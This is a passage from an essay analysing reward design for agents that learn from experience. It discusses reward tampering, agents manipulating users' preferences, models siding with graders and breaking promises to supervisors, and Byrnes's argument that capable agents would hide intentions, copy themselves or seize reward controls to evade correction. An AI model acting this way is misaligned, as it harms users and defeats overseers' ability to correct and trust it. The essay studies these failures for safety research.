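| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The large difference between the two appears only in the later ratings. The benefit of training on hindsight also carried over slightly to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up facts, it raised the average score from 0.44 to 0.50, while the score after training on immediate ratings was 0.43.

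The experiment favoured hindsight in some respects. Participants were acting out requirements that the researchers had given them, and each outcome was a simple fact that they could not miss. The outcomes of advice on careers or marriages would take years to appear and would depend on much else besides the advice. Users may also leave before anyone asks them again, and those who leave probably include many of the least satisfied. Waiting also doesn't help users who never discover the mistake, such as the Claude users who kept approving of conversations that had misled them.

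People also learn more in hindsight about what they did than about what they passed up. In Liang and colleagues' study with people, shoppers who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. So a chatbot could talk them out of a good purchase without lowering its rating, much as the booking assistant learned to talk its users out of their trips.

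## Can users correct a bad reward by adjusting it?

Silver and Sutton want users' feedback to change the reward function while the agent learns, so that no one has to write a perfect one at the start. For example, an AI coach that has been maximizing step counts would give more weight to sleep after its user complains of being tired. This can fix faults that users notice quickly and can undo. It does much less to prevent an injury that takes six months to appear, because the user's feedback stays positive until then.

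### Two loops, one inside the other

The scheme has an inner loop that trains the agent and an outer loop that changes what the training rewards. Silver and Sutton describe both in words, but a simple version is easy to write down. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be measured signals, such as steps and hours of sleep, and let $w_1, \dots, w_n$ be their weights. The inner loop looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return under the current weights:

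$$\pi_w = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \,(w_1 x_{1,t} + \dots + w_n x_{n,t})\Big].$$

The outer loop looks for the weights whose policy gets the best feedback $F$ from the user, for example the highest satisfaction score:

$$w^\star = \arg\max_w \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[F].$$

The outer loop can change the policy only through the weights. In practice, the inner loop would train the policy for a few weeks, the user would rate the result, and the outer loop would use that rating to shift the weights slightly before the next round of training. The proposed reward is more flexible than a weighted sum, because the neural network that computes it would also take in the agent's conversations with the user.

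Adjustable rewards are appealing because a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning. A wristband that reports once a minute produces 10,080 readings a week, while the user might give one rating. But one rating a week provides very little information about the weights. If it takes a month to tell whether changing one weight makes the user happier, testing three weights one at a time takes three months, and testing a hundred takes more than eight years. Pooling ratings from many users, changing several weights at once, or understanding what users say would speed this up. Ratings could also drop because the user had a bad month at work, which would shift the weights when they didn't need to change.

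Silver and Sutton leave most of the details open. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* asks which observations should become rewards, how their meaning should change with context, and which signal should take priority when two conflict. Silver and Sutton also don't specify how often the reward should change, whether $F$ means how the user feels today or over several years, or whose feedback counts.

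According to one of the essay's footnotes, the user's feedback can also be seen as the agent's real objective, and the weighted signals as a means that the agent constructs to achieve it. An agent with that objective gains by influencing the user's ratings, whereas it gets no direct reward from a good rating if training rewards only the weighted signals.

### The case for gradual correction

Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that such agents may be harder to interpret. They also see some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, and it can notice when its behaviour distresses people and change course. People can often correct a bad reward function step by step. Learning from the physical world also takes time, as in a drug trial, and this may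 slow AI's self-improvement.

Their main example is an old thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible uses up the whole Earth. With an adjustable reward, signs of human concern would change the AI's goal before it got that far. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system. They concede that an adjustable reward doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, meaning an exact match between what the AI pursues and what people want.

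An agent rewarded for steps may accurately predict its user's misery and carry on, because misery doesn't lower the step count. The user's distress affects what the agent does only if the reward function counts it or the outer loop responds by changing the weights. Correction also takes time, because the user has to wait as long as the agent does for the physical consequences to appear.

The argument is strong for ordinary mistakes. OpenAI began withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users within days of releasing it, and Cursor's engineers changed their coding agent's reward when the agent began avoiding edits. But in both cases staff investigated and decided what to change, so neither shows an automatic outer loop finding the fault.

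### Three plans and a knee

Suppose a coach chooses among three exercise plans, and its reward is the user's daily steps, in thousands, plus $w$ times their hours of sleep. Plan C includes long, steep descents.

| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Hours of sleep | Reward at $w = 1$ | Reward at $w = 1.5$ | How the user fares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 6 | 20 | 23 | Exhausted within days |
| B | 10 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 21.25 | Well |
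| C | 12 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 23.25 | Well, then a knee injury after six months |

At $w = 1$ the agent chooses plan A. The user complains of exhaustion, so the outer loop raises $w$ to 1.5. Plan C scores higher than plan A once $w$ exceeds about 1.33, the solution of $14 + 6w = 12 + 7.5w$, so the agent switches to C. The user sleeps well, walks a lot and gives excellent ratings. The scheme works as Silver and Sutton hoped until the user's knee gives out after six months.

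Plan B would have avoided the injury, but no value of $w$ gives it the highest score. B and C give the same amount of sleep and C gives 2,000 more steps, so C always scores 2 points more. Any other formula that rises with both steps and sleep would also rank C above B. Giving steps a negative weight would put B ahead of C, but then a plan with the same sleep and no walking would score higher than both.

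For the agent to choose B, the reward has to count something else, such as knee pain, and the user has no reason to ask for that until their knee hurts. Even then, adding a heavy penalty for knee pain may not be enough. Suppose the penalty rules out plan C, and plan A is harmless to knees. At $w = 1.5$, A scores 23 and B scores 21.25, so the injured user gets the exhausting plan again. They then have to complain until $w$ passes 2.67.

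Silver and Sutton could answer that their reward network takes the user's messages as input, so it could respond to a sore knee in the second month without anyone adding a sensor. That's an advantage over a fixed list of signals, and it would help if the soreness came well before the damage. An agent with some medical knowledge might avoid plan C from the start. But it would then rely on what experts already believe about knees, and grounded rewards were meant to make agents depend less on such judgements.

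The weights also mix what users want with what they believe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they think will bring it about. Few people want steps for their own sake, so a user who puts a high weight on them is mostly expressing a belief that more walking is healthy. That belief is wrong on plan C, and the user's feedback can't correct it while the user still holds it.

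### What earlier systems adjusted

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) describes a close technical precedent. An agent tuned part of its own objective, including the discount factor $\gamma$, while it learned to play Atari video games. The discount factor determines how far ahead the agent looks.

Let $\theta$ be the numbers in the agent's network and $\eta$ the adjustable part of the objective. The agent first learns from a stretch of experience $\tau$ using the current $\eta$:

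$$\theta' = \theta + f(\tau, \theta, \eta).$$

It then tries out the new numbers $\theta'$ on a later stretch of experience and measures its performance with an outer objective $J'$, whose own settings stay fixed. The algorithm calculates how a slightly different $\eta$ would have changed the result:

$$\frac{\partial J'}{\partial \eta} = \frac{\partial J'}{\partial \theta'} \cdot \frac{d\theta'}{d\eta}.$$

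The last factor measures how $\eta$ changed the agent, and the factor before it measures whether that change helps. The algorithm then moves $\eta$ in the direction that improves $J'$. The method outperformed the best earlier agents across 57 games.

The outer objective came from the game's score and settings that the designers chose, so the agent inferred nothing about any person. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) goes further, using a neural network to learn the target of the agent's updates. It also cites work that uses the same method to learn intrinsic rewards, which an agent generates for itself. Replacing the game score with a user's satisfaction would come close to Silver and Sutton's scheme. But Xu and colleagues had 200 million frames of play per game and a score that defined success, while a coach would have only occasional ratings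 from someone who may be mistaken about their own health.

Timing is another difficulty, because the method evaluates a change in $\eta$ by the experience that soon follows. In the knee example, next month's rating would reflect better sleep under the new weight. The injury would come later, and the algorithm would have little chance of tracing it back to that adjustment.

Changing $\eta$ also left the agent with estimates of future reward based on the old objective. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the agent $\eta$ as an extra input, so that it learned how to act under different settings of $\eta$. A coach built this way could change its plan as soon as the user changed the weights.

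Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach in 2017 with inverse reward design, which treats a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted. The agent asks which true rewards would have made the written one a sensible choice for the situations the designer had in mind:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{written}) \propto P(\text{written} \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true}).$$

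The agent stays uncertain about anything outside the situations the reward was written for. In one example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. The reward is no evidence that lava is harmless, so a cautious robot goes around it.

An agent like this could choose plan B before anyone gets hurt. Suppose $w$ is 3, so the plans score 32, 32.5 and 34.5, and plan C includes three hours a week of steep descents, which the user has never tried. If the agent models each of those hours as worth anywhere from −1 to +1 point, C might be worth only 31.5. If it ranks plans by their worst case, it picks B. But it would also reject harmless new activities such as swimming, and it can only be cautious about descents if it records them.

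In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats a person and an agent as players with a shared reward that only the person knows. The agent learns about the reward from the person's behaviour, and the person can act in ways that teach it. The agent has a reason to ask questions and accept correction because both help it earn the reward. But it can learn only what the person knows. The user with plan C knows that a ruined knee is bad, but not that this plan will ruin it, so the agent can't learn about the danger by watching the user.

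Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to write reward functions as code. In Eureka, GPT-4 read the code for a simulated robot task, wrote a reward function, and revised the function using statistics from training. Its rewards did better than those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Text2Reward, another system from 2023, can also revise the code after people watch the robot and comment in ordinary language. A coach that used this method could add a term for knee pain when the user first mentioned it, which adjusting $w$ cannot do. But these systems did most of their learning in simulators, where a bad reward can't injure anyone.

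| Method | What people supply | What the system infers about them |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-gradient reinforcement learning | A fixed outer objective, such as a game score | Nothing |
| Inverse reward design | A reward function and the situations they wrote it for | Which rewards they might have meant |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Their behaviour, including deliberate teaching | The reward that they know and the agent doesn't |
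| Rewards written by language models | A description of the task, a measure of success or comments | What their words imply |
| User-adjusted reward function | A goal and feedback such as satisfaction | At least which weights bring better feedback |

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on agents of roughly this kind, thinks the scheme would fail dangerously. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees that powerful future AI will learn mostly through reinforcement learning, but he expects agents built this way to cooperate with people only as long as the agents benefit.

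He starts from the premise that a sufficiently capable agent could increase any reward of the kind they propose by behaving terribly. It could raise the fitness reward by forcing its user to exercise on pain of death, drugging them to sleep, or attaching their step counter to a paint shaker. It could raise a Spanish exam result five years away by stealing money in case that proved useful, then bribing the examiner. Including people's feedback or distress in the reward doesn't solve this, because the agent could force people to give the right signals or modify them so that they do.

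Byrnes quotes a podcast in which Silver imagined an AI whose overall goal is to support human well-being, and which would change its behavior as soon as its paperclip-making caused distress. Silver added that getting this right needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes asks what code would give an AI that goal, and offers to find the loophole in any answer.

A commenter replied that ordinary feedback would prevent Byrnes's examples, because an agent that is still learning is too weak to coerce anyone and its first attempts would earn bad feedback. The commenter expected subtler failures, such as an agent that learns to propose what people think is good instead of what is good. Byrnes answered that a strong learner moves past its early lessons. A chess program learns that losing its queen is bad, but it still discovers queen sacrifices. That's true, but a chess program can lose its queen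 millions of times while it learns. An agent dealing with real people gets far fewer attempts, so it would have to work out most of a coercive strategy in advance.

The premise rests on examples and a challenge, which don't prove that every reward leads to disaster. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues partly supports it because it implies that no useful simplification of the true reward is safe against every possible policy. But the theorem doesn't establish how bad the results would be, which depends on what the agent can do. For example, a coaching agent that can only choose among messages written by people can't hold anybody hostage.

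Choosing carefully among the available rewards doesn't help if they are all bad. Byrnes imagines the outer loop as a small learning system that responds to "good" and "bad" buttons by setting the weights on a hundred measurements, and he calls the range of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". The knee example has the same problem on a smaller scale, because no weight selects the plan that is good for the user. But adding a measurement of knee pain creates a reward that does. Adding measurements would always fail only if every measurement anyone could add left a serious loophole. Byrnes makes this plausible for an agent that can overpower people, but not for a weaker one.

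Developers normally deal with bad behaviour by trial and error: they turn the agent off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this to work for quite a while and to yield profitable products, but to stop working once an agent is good enough at planning to plan around correction as it would any other obstacle. Just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its programmers to edit it may hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere. He adds that earlier warning signs might not help, because developers would train away the visible failure and carry on.

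Another commenter said a defender of Silver might argue that the sketch is incomplete, but that developers will have time to improve it before AI can do anything catastrophic. Byrnes replied that nobody knows whether the problem can be solved at all. A different commenter suggested that reward hacking might also limit AI's abilities. Agents that write impressive papers with false results aren't much use, so developers might have to solve the problem before they could build anything very powerful.

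Byrnes thinks developers could avoid that obstacle, but that doing so wouldn't make AI safe. They could give the owner a reward button to press only after checking that a project had worked. An "undo" option would reverse the training if the owner later regretted pressing it. He argues that an agent rewarded this way could earn its owner a billion dollars, and would still have a reason to seize the button once it could. The commenter objected that so much human checking would destroy most of the value of automation. Byrnes's answer is reasonable for projects with a clear result, since an owner can check a bank balance without understanding the business. It is less convincing for research, where he thinks people would reward persuasive arguments whether or not they were correct.

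Both sides expect trial and error to work on weaker agents, so its successes there don't settle the dispute. They disagree about whether developers will find a lasting solution before agents can resist correction.

The remaining premise is that nothing in this kind of training would make an agent care about people. Most humans have social instincts that make them value other people for their own sake. Language models pick up human habits from human text, so Byrnes counts a chatbot's kindness as some evidence that it will behave well. An agent trained only on its own experience would have neither those instincts nor those habits. It could learn what people want and how they react by observing them, but it would have no reason to care about them except as a means to reward.

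This applies most directly to systems like the one Ineffable Intelligence plans, which would learn without human text or imitation. It applies less to a health coach that starts as a language model, though heavy reinforcement learning could weaken the habits it learned from human text. Byrnes's follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that these failures will be a serious problem for future agents because their reward functions are written in code, not natural language. Eureka and Text2Reward weaken this argument because they use a language model to turn instructions into reward code, but someone still has to notice when that code rewards the wrong thing.

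Byrnes suspects that a suitable reward function exists, because some people are both highly capable and kind, but he says that neither he nor anyone else has a plan for one. He also considers rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. That might remove the motive for elaborate schemes, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

### Which errors get corrected in time

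If a coach can't resist its developers, whether gradual correction works depends mostly on the kind of error. Exhaustion from plan A is easy to correct because the user feels it within days, can report it every morning, and recovers after a few good nights. Even a crude outer loop should eventually fix it, since a wrong adjustment leads only to another bad week.

When an agent has many users, an error that takes longer to show harms many more people. Suppose a coach moves 1,000 people a month on to plan C, and the injuries begin after six months. By then about 6,000 people are following the plan. If the plan ruined their sleep instead, the first complaints would arrive the next day, when only about 33 people had started.

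Rare harm is hard to detect even with thousands of users. Suppose 5 in 1,000 people injure a knee each year, and a plan raises that to 6. Among 10,000 users, there would be about 60 injuries instead of 50. Two groups of that size often differ by ten injuries through chance alone, so the increase would not be clear evidence that the outer loop should change the weights.

Some errors can't be undone by the time somebody notices them. Restoring the coach's earlier settings won't heal a knee that the user has already injured. Byrnes makes a related point about agents that keep learning. When such an agent wrongly expects a plan to be good, it usually discovers the mistake by trying the plan. The exceptions are irreversible actions, where the agent discovers the mistake too late to fix it, and situations that the agent deliberately avoids, where it never gets the experience that would correct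 its expectations.

An adjustable reward can be worse than a fixed one when users never notice the harm. Their good ratings push the weights further in the direction that caused it, as can happen when a chatbot earns approval through flattery. A fixed reward would continue the same mistake but not make it worse.

Feedback also leaves out people who have no way to give it. Suppose the coach's user has a baby, and the coach raises the user's sleep from 6 hours to 7.5 by suggesting that their partner handle all the night feeds. The user's ratings improve, while the partner loses an hour and a half of sleep a night. This reaches the outer loop only if the partner complains and the user passes the complaint on. The problem is worse in a shop, where the owner adjusts the reward and may be happy with an agent that overcharges customers. Silver and Sutton mention "human concern" in the paperclip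 example, but the mechanism they describe relies on users' feedback, and they don't explain how anyone else's concern would reach the reward function.

Developers can limit the damage by testing each new reward on a few people first. If 50 users had tried plan C for six months, 50 people would have been at risk instead of 6,000. But a developer who waits six months after every change can make only two changes a year, whereas Cursor can release a retrained coding agent every five hours. The test also works only if the harm appears within six months and somebody is checking for it.

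## When does an agent gain more by changing the user or the signal than by serving the user?

Suppose an agent chooses someone's evening reading, and its reward is the reader's weekly rating. The reader likes long history articles and rates a week of them 3. If the agent sent celebrity gossip instead, the reader would rate it 1 for the first two weeks, then acquire a taste for it and rate it 5 from the third week on.

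Over $H$ weeks, history earns $3H$ points and gossip earns $1 + 1 + 5(H-2) = 5H - 8$, so gossip earns more when $H$ is above 4.

| Weeks counted | Ratings for history | Ratings for gossip | Gossip, by the reader's original taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 17 | 5 |
| 52 | 156 | 252 | 52 |

The last column assumes that the reader, with the tastes they had at the start, would have rated every week of gossip 1. By those ratings, gossip is worse than history at every horizon. But the developer sees only the actual ratings, which dip for two weeks and then settle at 5 instead of 3, and would probably think this was an improvement.

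An agent that counts all future weeks but discounts them prefers gossip when its discount factor is above about 0.71 a week, or 0.952 a day. With the daily factor of 0.95 from the first fitness example, the agent would narrowly prefer history, but with 0.96 it would prefer gossip.

A good coach could produce the same ratings. Suppose a user who hardly moves rates gentle stretching 3. They rate running 1 for two miserable weeks, then come to love it and rate it 5. Most people would want the coach to suggest running, though no one could tell this case from the gossip example by the ratings alone.

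### Finding the incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. It has nodes for the agent's decision, facts about the world, and the reward, with arrows showing which nodes affect which. In the reading example, arrows run from the choice of articles to this week's rating and to the reader's taste. Another arrow runs from the reader's taste to later ratings.

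Tom Everitt and colleagues used these diagrams in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) to test whether an agent might gain if a variable changed. A variable passes if a chain of arrows leads from it to the reward after irrelevant arrows are removed. The reader's taste passes, and so does the weather for a fitness coach, because rain reduces step counts, even though the coach can't control the weather. Carey (2020) objects in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that the test overstates an agent's incentives because it counts events the agent can't bring about.

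A variable passes the later test if a chain runs from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the reward. Taste still passes this test, but rain does not. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an instrumental control incentive and distinguishes it from a response incentive, where the agent gains by *reacting* to a variable. A coach that moves the walk indoors when it rains is acting on a response incentive.

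The agent can gain by controlling the variable only if the diagram has such a chain. Even then, control is sure to benefit the agent only under some set of numbers, which may not be the actual ones. The reading agent's diagram has the same chain through taste at four weeks and at five, and the two cases differ only in their numbers. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the method can't compare the strength of incentives and that someone has to know the causal links beforehand. According to *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), the results also covered only one agent making one decision, whereas a coach makes hundreds.

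Everitt and other colleagues applied the same kind of diagram to reward tampering, which means changing the process that produces the reward. A fitness agent could tamper with the sensor, as with Byrnes's paint shaker, edit the stored step counts, or talk the user into feedback that makes the reward function easier to satisfy. In all three cases, a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision to its reward without passing through the user's health. Developers can block the path through the stored step counts by keeping the log where the agent can't write to it, but they can hardly block the path through the user's feedback, because the agent has to talk to the user to do its job.

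One remedy is for the agent to judge all its plans by its current reward function. It then gains nothing by making next month's function easier to satisfy, but it may have a reason to prevent correction. In the knee example, the user's complaint moves the coach from plan A, which scores 20 a day under the present weights, to plan C, which scores 19.5. Under those weights, a coach that foresees this gains half a point a day if the user never complains. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent could plan as if its reward function will never change. That removes the motive to prevent correction, but it would also leave the agent badly prepared for changes when they came.

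### Steering the choice of goal

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their reward function while already acting on it, as Silver and Sutton's agents would. They call the learning process riggable if the agent can steer it towards a reward function that is easier to optimise. In an unriggable process, the reward function $\hat R$ that the agent expects to end up with is the same under any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$:

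$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat R] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\hat R].$$

Suppose a coach thinks its user is equally likely to want strength or endurance. Strength training scores 10 if the goal is strength and 2 if it is endurance. Endurance training scores 6 if the goal is endurance. The coach takes its goal from what the user says, and it can spend an hour of training time, worth one point, persuading the user to say "strength".

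| What the coach does | Goal it ends up with | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Trains strength without asking | An even mixture of both | 6 |
| Asks a neutral question | Strength or endurance, with equal chances | 8 |
| Persuades the user first, then trains strength | Strength | 9 |

The coach chooses persuasion, which wastes an hour and makes it no more likely that the user wanted strength in the first place. Training strength straight away would score 10 for a user who wanted strength and 2 for one who wanted endurance, while persuading first scores 9 and 1. The coach therefore picks a plan that is worse for both goals than one it rejected. Armstrong and colleagues list such choices among the pitfalls of these designs, along with agents that refuse to learn or that "learn" things they already know.

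Their other property is uninfluenceability, which means that the agent learns its reward function by learning facts about its environment. For example, the coach could treat what the user wanted before the conversation as a fact, and the user's answers as evidence about it. The coach would know that after an hour of persuasion the user will say "strength" whatever they originally wanted, so the odds would stay even and the coach would gain nothing by persuading. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reverse also holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

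This requires a fairly good user model, because the coach has to know how much its own words influenced the user's answer. It also requires the user to already have a preference that the coach can learn. Someone who has never exercised may have no view about strength and endurance until they try both, and how the coach introduces them will affect which one they come to prefer.

The simplest version of the user-adjusted reward function is riggable, because the weights change with the user's feedback and the coach's behaviour affects that feedback. A coach can gain from this if it plans over months, but not if it plans only as far as the next adjustment.

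### Whose preferences count?

If the agent can change what a person wants, somebody has to decide which wants it should satisfy. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write $\theta_t$ for everything about a person at time $t$ that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. $R_\theta$ is the reward as a person in state $\theta$ would judge it. Each action may change both the world and $\theta$. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every state the person could reach.

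The reading example is ambiguous, provided the reader's acquired taste prefers gossip to history. These are three possible objectives for the agent, with the total each plan earns over a year:

| Whose judgement counts | Formula | History | Gossip | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's, week by week | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | 156 | 252 | Gossip |
| The reader's at the start | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | 156 | 52 | History |
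| The reader's at the end | $\sum_t R_{\theta_{\text{end}}}$ | 156 | 260 | Gossip |

Recommendation systems trained on clicks are closest to the week-by-week objective, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who at first rates an agent's attempt to show him conspiracy theories at −100. After the agent has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates the same action at +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the week-by-week objective favours converting him.

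Using the original taste locks in whatever state the user was in when the agent arrived, even though it seems safer. If Bob already believes in conspiracies, an agent that follows his first judgement will always show them to him. Similarly, the coach would never suggest running. A therapy chatbot built on a client's initial preferences might encourage the client's existing unhealthy thoughts, even if the client would later have questioned them.

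The objectives treat the running and gossip cases the same way because both have the same numbers. Carroll and colleagues make this point by retelling one of their own examples with a different story and the same mathematics. The change of story can make the influence look welcome, so the right objective may depend on facts that the formal model leaves out.

They compared eight objectives, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously good. Every objective either encouraged influence that people would object to or was so restrictive that doing nothing was the only optimal behaviour in many settings. Requiring all versions of the user to agree would also rule out running, because the user who hardly moves rates running 1.

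This doesn't prove that no acceptable objective exists, and Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose wishes change without first settling the theory. The user's stated goal can also help, because it can capture a wish that a weekly rating misses. Someone may hate running this week and still want to become a person who runs. But goals change too. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Whichever request the assistant follows, it overrules what Alice asked for at the other time.

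### From an incentive to behaviour

An agent has an incentive to change its user if doing so would earn more reward, but training may not find a policy that does this.

Suppose the reading agent learns only by trial and error and tries gossip at random in one week out of a hundred. It has to send gossip three weeks running before it sees its first 5, which would take about 19,000 years on average with one reader. With a million readers, it would happen to one of them roughly every week. So an agent that learns from one person, as Javed would like, is much less likely to discover the change than one that pools data from many readers. A gradual drift towards gossip could be easier to find, if each small step loses little reward.

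In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger and colleagues study systems that change the data they later receive. A recommender that predicts clicks, for instance, can become more accurate by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable. They call an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if it were not there.

Krueger and colleagues tested learners that were supposed to maximize only immediate reward. In a small game, one action lowered the current reward and raised the next one, so these learners should never have taken it. Some did, particularly under population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and replaces the worst with copies of the best. In a simulated recommender, this kind of training also made the users change more.

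The same thing could happen with the reading agent. Suppose each version learns only from the current week's rating, but the company compares versions after eight weeks and keeps the best. By then, sending history has earned 24 points and sending gossip has earned 32, so the company keeps the version that sends gossip, even though no version planned beyond the current week. An ordinary two-month product test has the same effect.

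None of this requires an agent that wants a high rating. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. For example, it would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. Turner argues that deep RL won't generally produce such agents, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the trained network needn't value or even represent reward.

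If Turner is right, the reader isn't much safer, because training can strengthen an agent's habit of sending gossip even if the agent has no interest in ratings. Training of roughly this sort taught Williams and colleagues' chatbots to encourage harmful plans. Turner's argument is more reassuring about tampering. An agent that doesn't value its ratings has no motive to edit the log where the company stores them, unless it happened to edit that log during training and was rewarded for it.

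Turner later added that his argument concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which strengthen rewarded actions without planning through a model of the world. *when is reward ever the optimization target* relays an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. An agent that predicts the ratings from several plans and picks the plan with the highest total aims at reward by design. It also doesn't need a million readers to learn that tastes adapt, because it could work that out from general knowledge of people. Silver and Sutton want agents that plan, so Turner's argument applies only partly to their proposal.

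### Do trained models aim at the grader?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether RL makes language models follow whatever they think their grader rewards. A model that serves users and one that seeks good grades behave alike as long as the grader rewards good service, so the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

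They took four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. They then generated thousands of documents, such as invented memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one coding style and another party wants the opposite. The other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European law. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. For a style $f$, such as single quotation marks instead of double ones, they measured

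$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ (grader wants } f\text{)} - \text{rate of } f \text{ (grader wants the opposite)}.$$

In both conditions, the other party disagrees with the grader. This disagreement matters because in preliminary tests, where the documents covered only one party, models inferred that everyone else wanted what that party wanted.

Models increasingly sided with the grader from the early to the late checkpoints. This increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, the gap changed comparatively little.

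The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also gives figures for honesty. A model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish its task without the tool. The documents describe either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

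| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it was given any of these documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. But the model became far more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. That honesty seems to depend on what the model thinks the grader is checking, which gives a developer less reason to welcome it.

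The team tested the method on models it had trained to please a known party, and the method usually identified that party. It was less reliable for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. Models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat at coding tasks also became more sensitive to the grader. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

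This is good evidence that sensitivity to the grader grew during one important training run. It doesn't show that a model will try to change what its grader wants, because these models only followed the preferences they had been taught. The effect also may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RL, and did not find it.

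Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) tries to explain why a trait becomes more common during RL. Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood describe a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that puts numbers on the training pressures behind such changes, and they report testing it across several RL pipelines. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) pursues a similar question with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

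$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z].$$

Here $z$ is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and $w$ is how much more likely a training update makes that answer, scaled to average 1. The covariance is the effect of selection, and it is positive if answers with the trait tend to earn more reward, whether or not the trait is the reason. The other term measures changes in the trait within answers. In one experiment, researchers held that term at zero while they trained a model on school mathematics for 20 steps, and tracked three features of its internal activity. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which it moved, but didn't determine how far it moved.

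Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion in a toy model. For example, suppose training has 1,000 updates, and each rewarded update makes a habit 1% more common. Guessing what the grader wants starts out 10,000 times rarer than each habit suited to a particular task. If there is only one task, both habits get 1,000 updates, so guessing stays 10,000 times rarer. If there are 100 tasks, each task's own habit gets ten updates and grows by about 10%. Guessing helps on every task, so it gets all 1,000 updates, grows 21,000-fold and ends up nearly twice as common as each task's own habit.

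Silver and Sutton's agent would serve whatever goals its users state, so its training would be about as varied as training can be. If the prediction is right, it would tend to learn the general strategy of working out what raises its reward. For a personal agent, that often means working out what its user will approve of.

### Taking away the gain

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop an agent from profiting when it changes its user. Most of them treat running and gossip alike.

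| Remedy | Does it need a user model? | Does gossip still pay? | Does running still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | No | No | No |
| Path-specific objective | Yes | No | Only if designers permit changes in taste |
| Penalty on predicted preference shift | Yes | No, if the penalty is large enough | Only if designers exempt it |
| Approval in advance (MONA) | No, but the overseer must understand the user | Only if the overseer approves | Only if the overseer approves |

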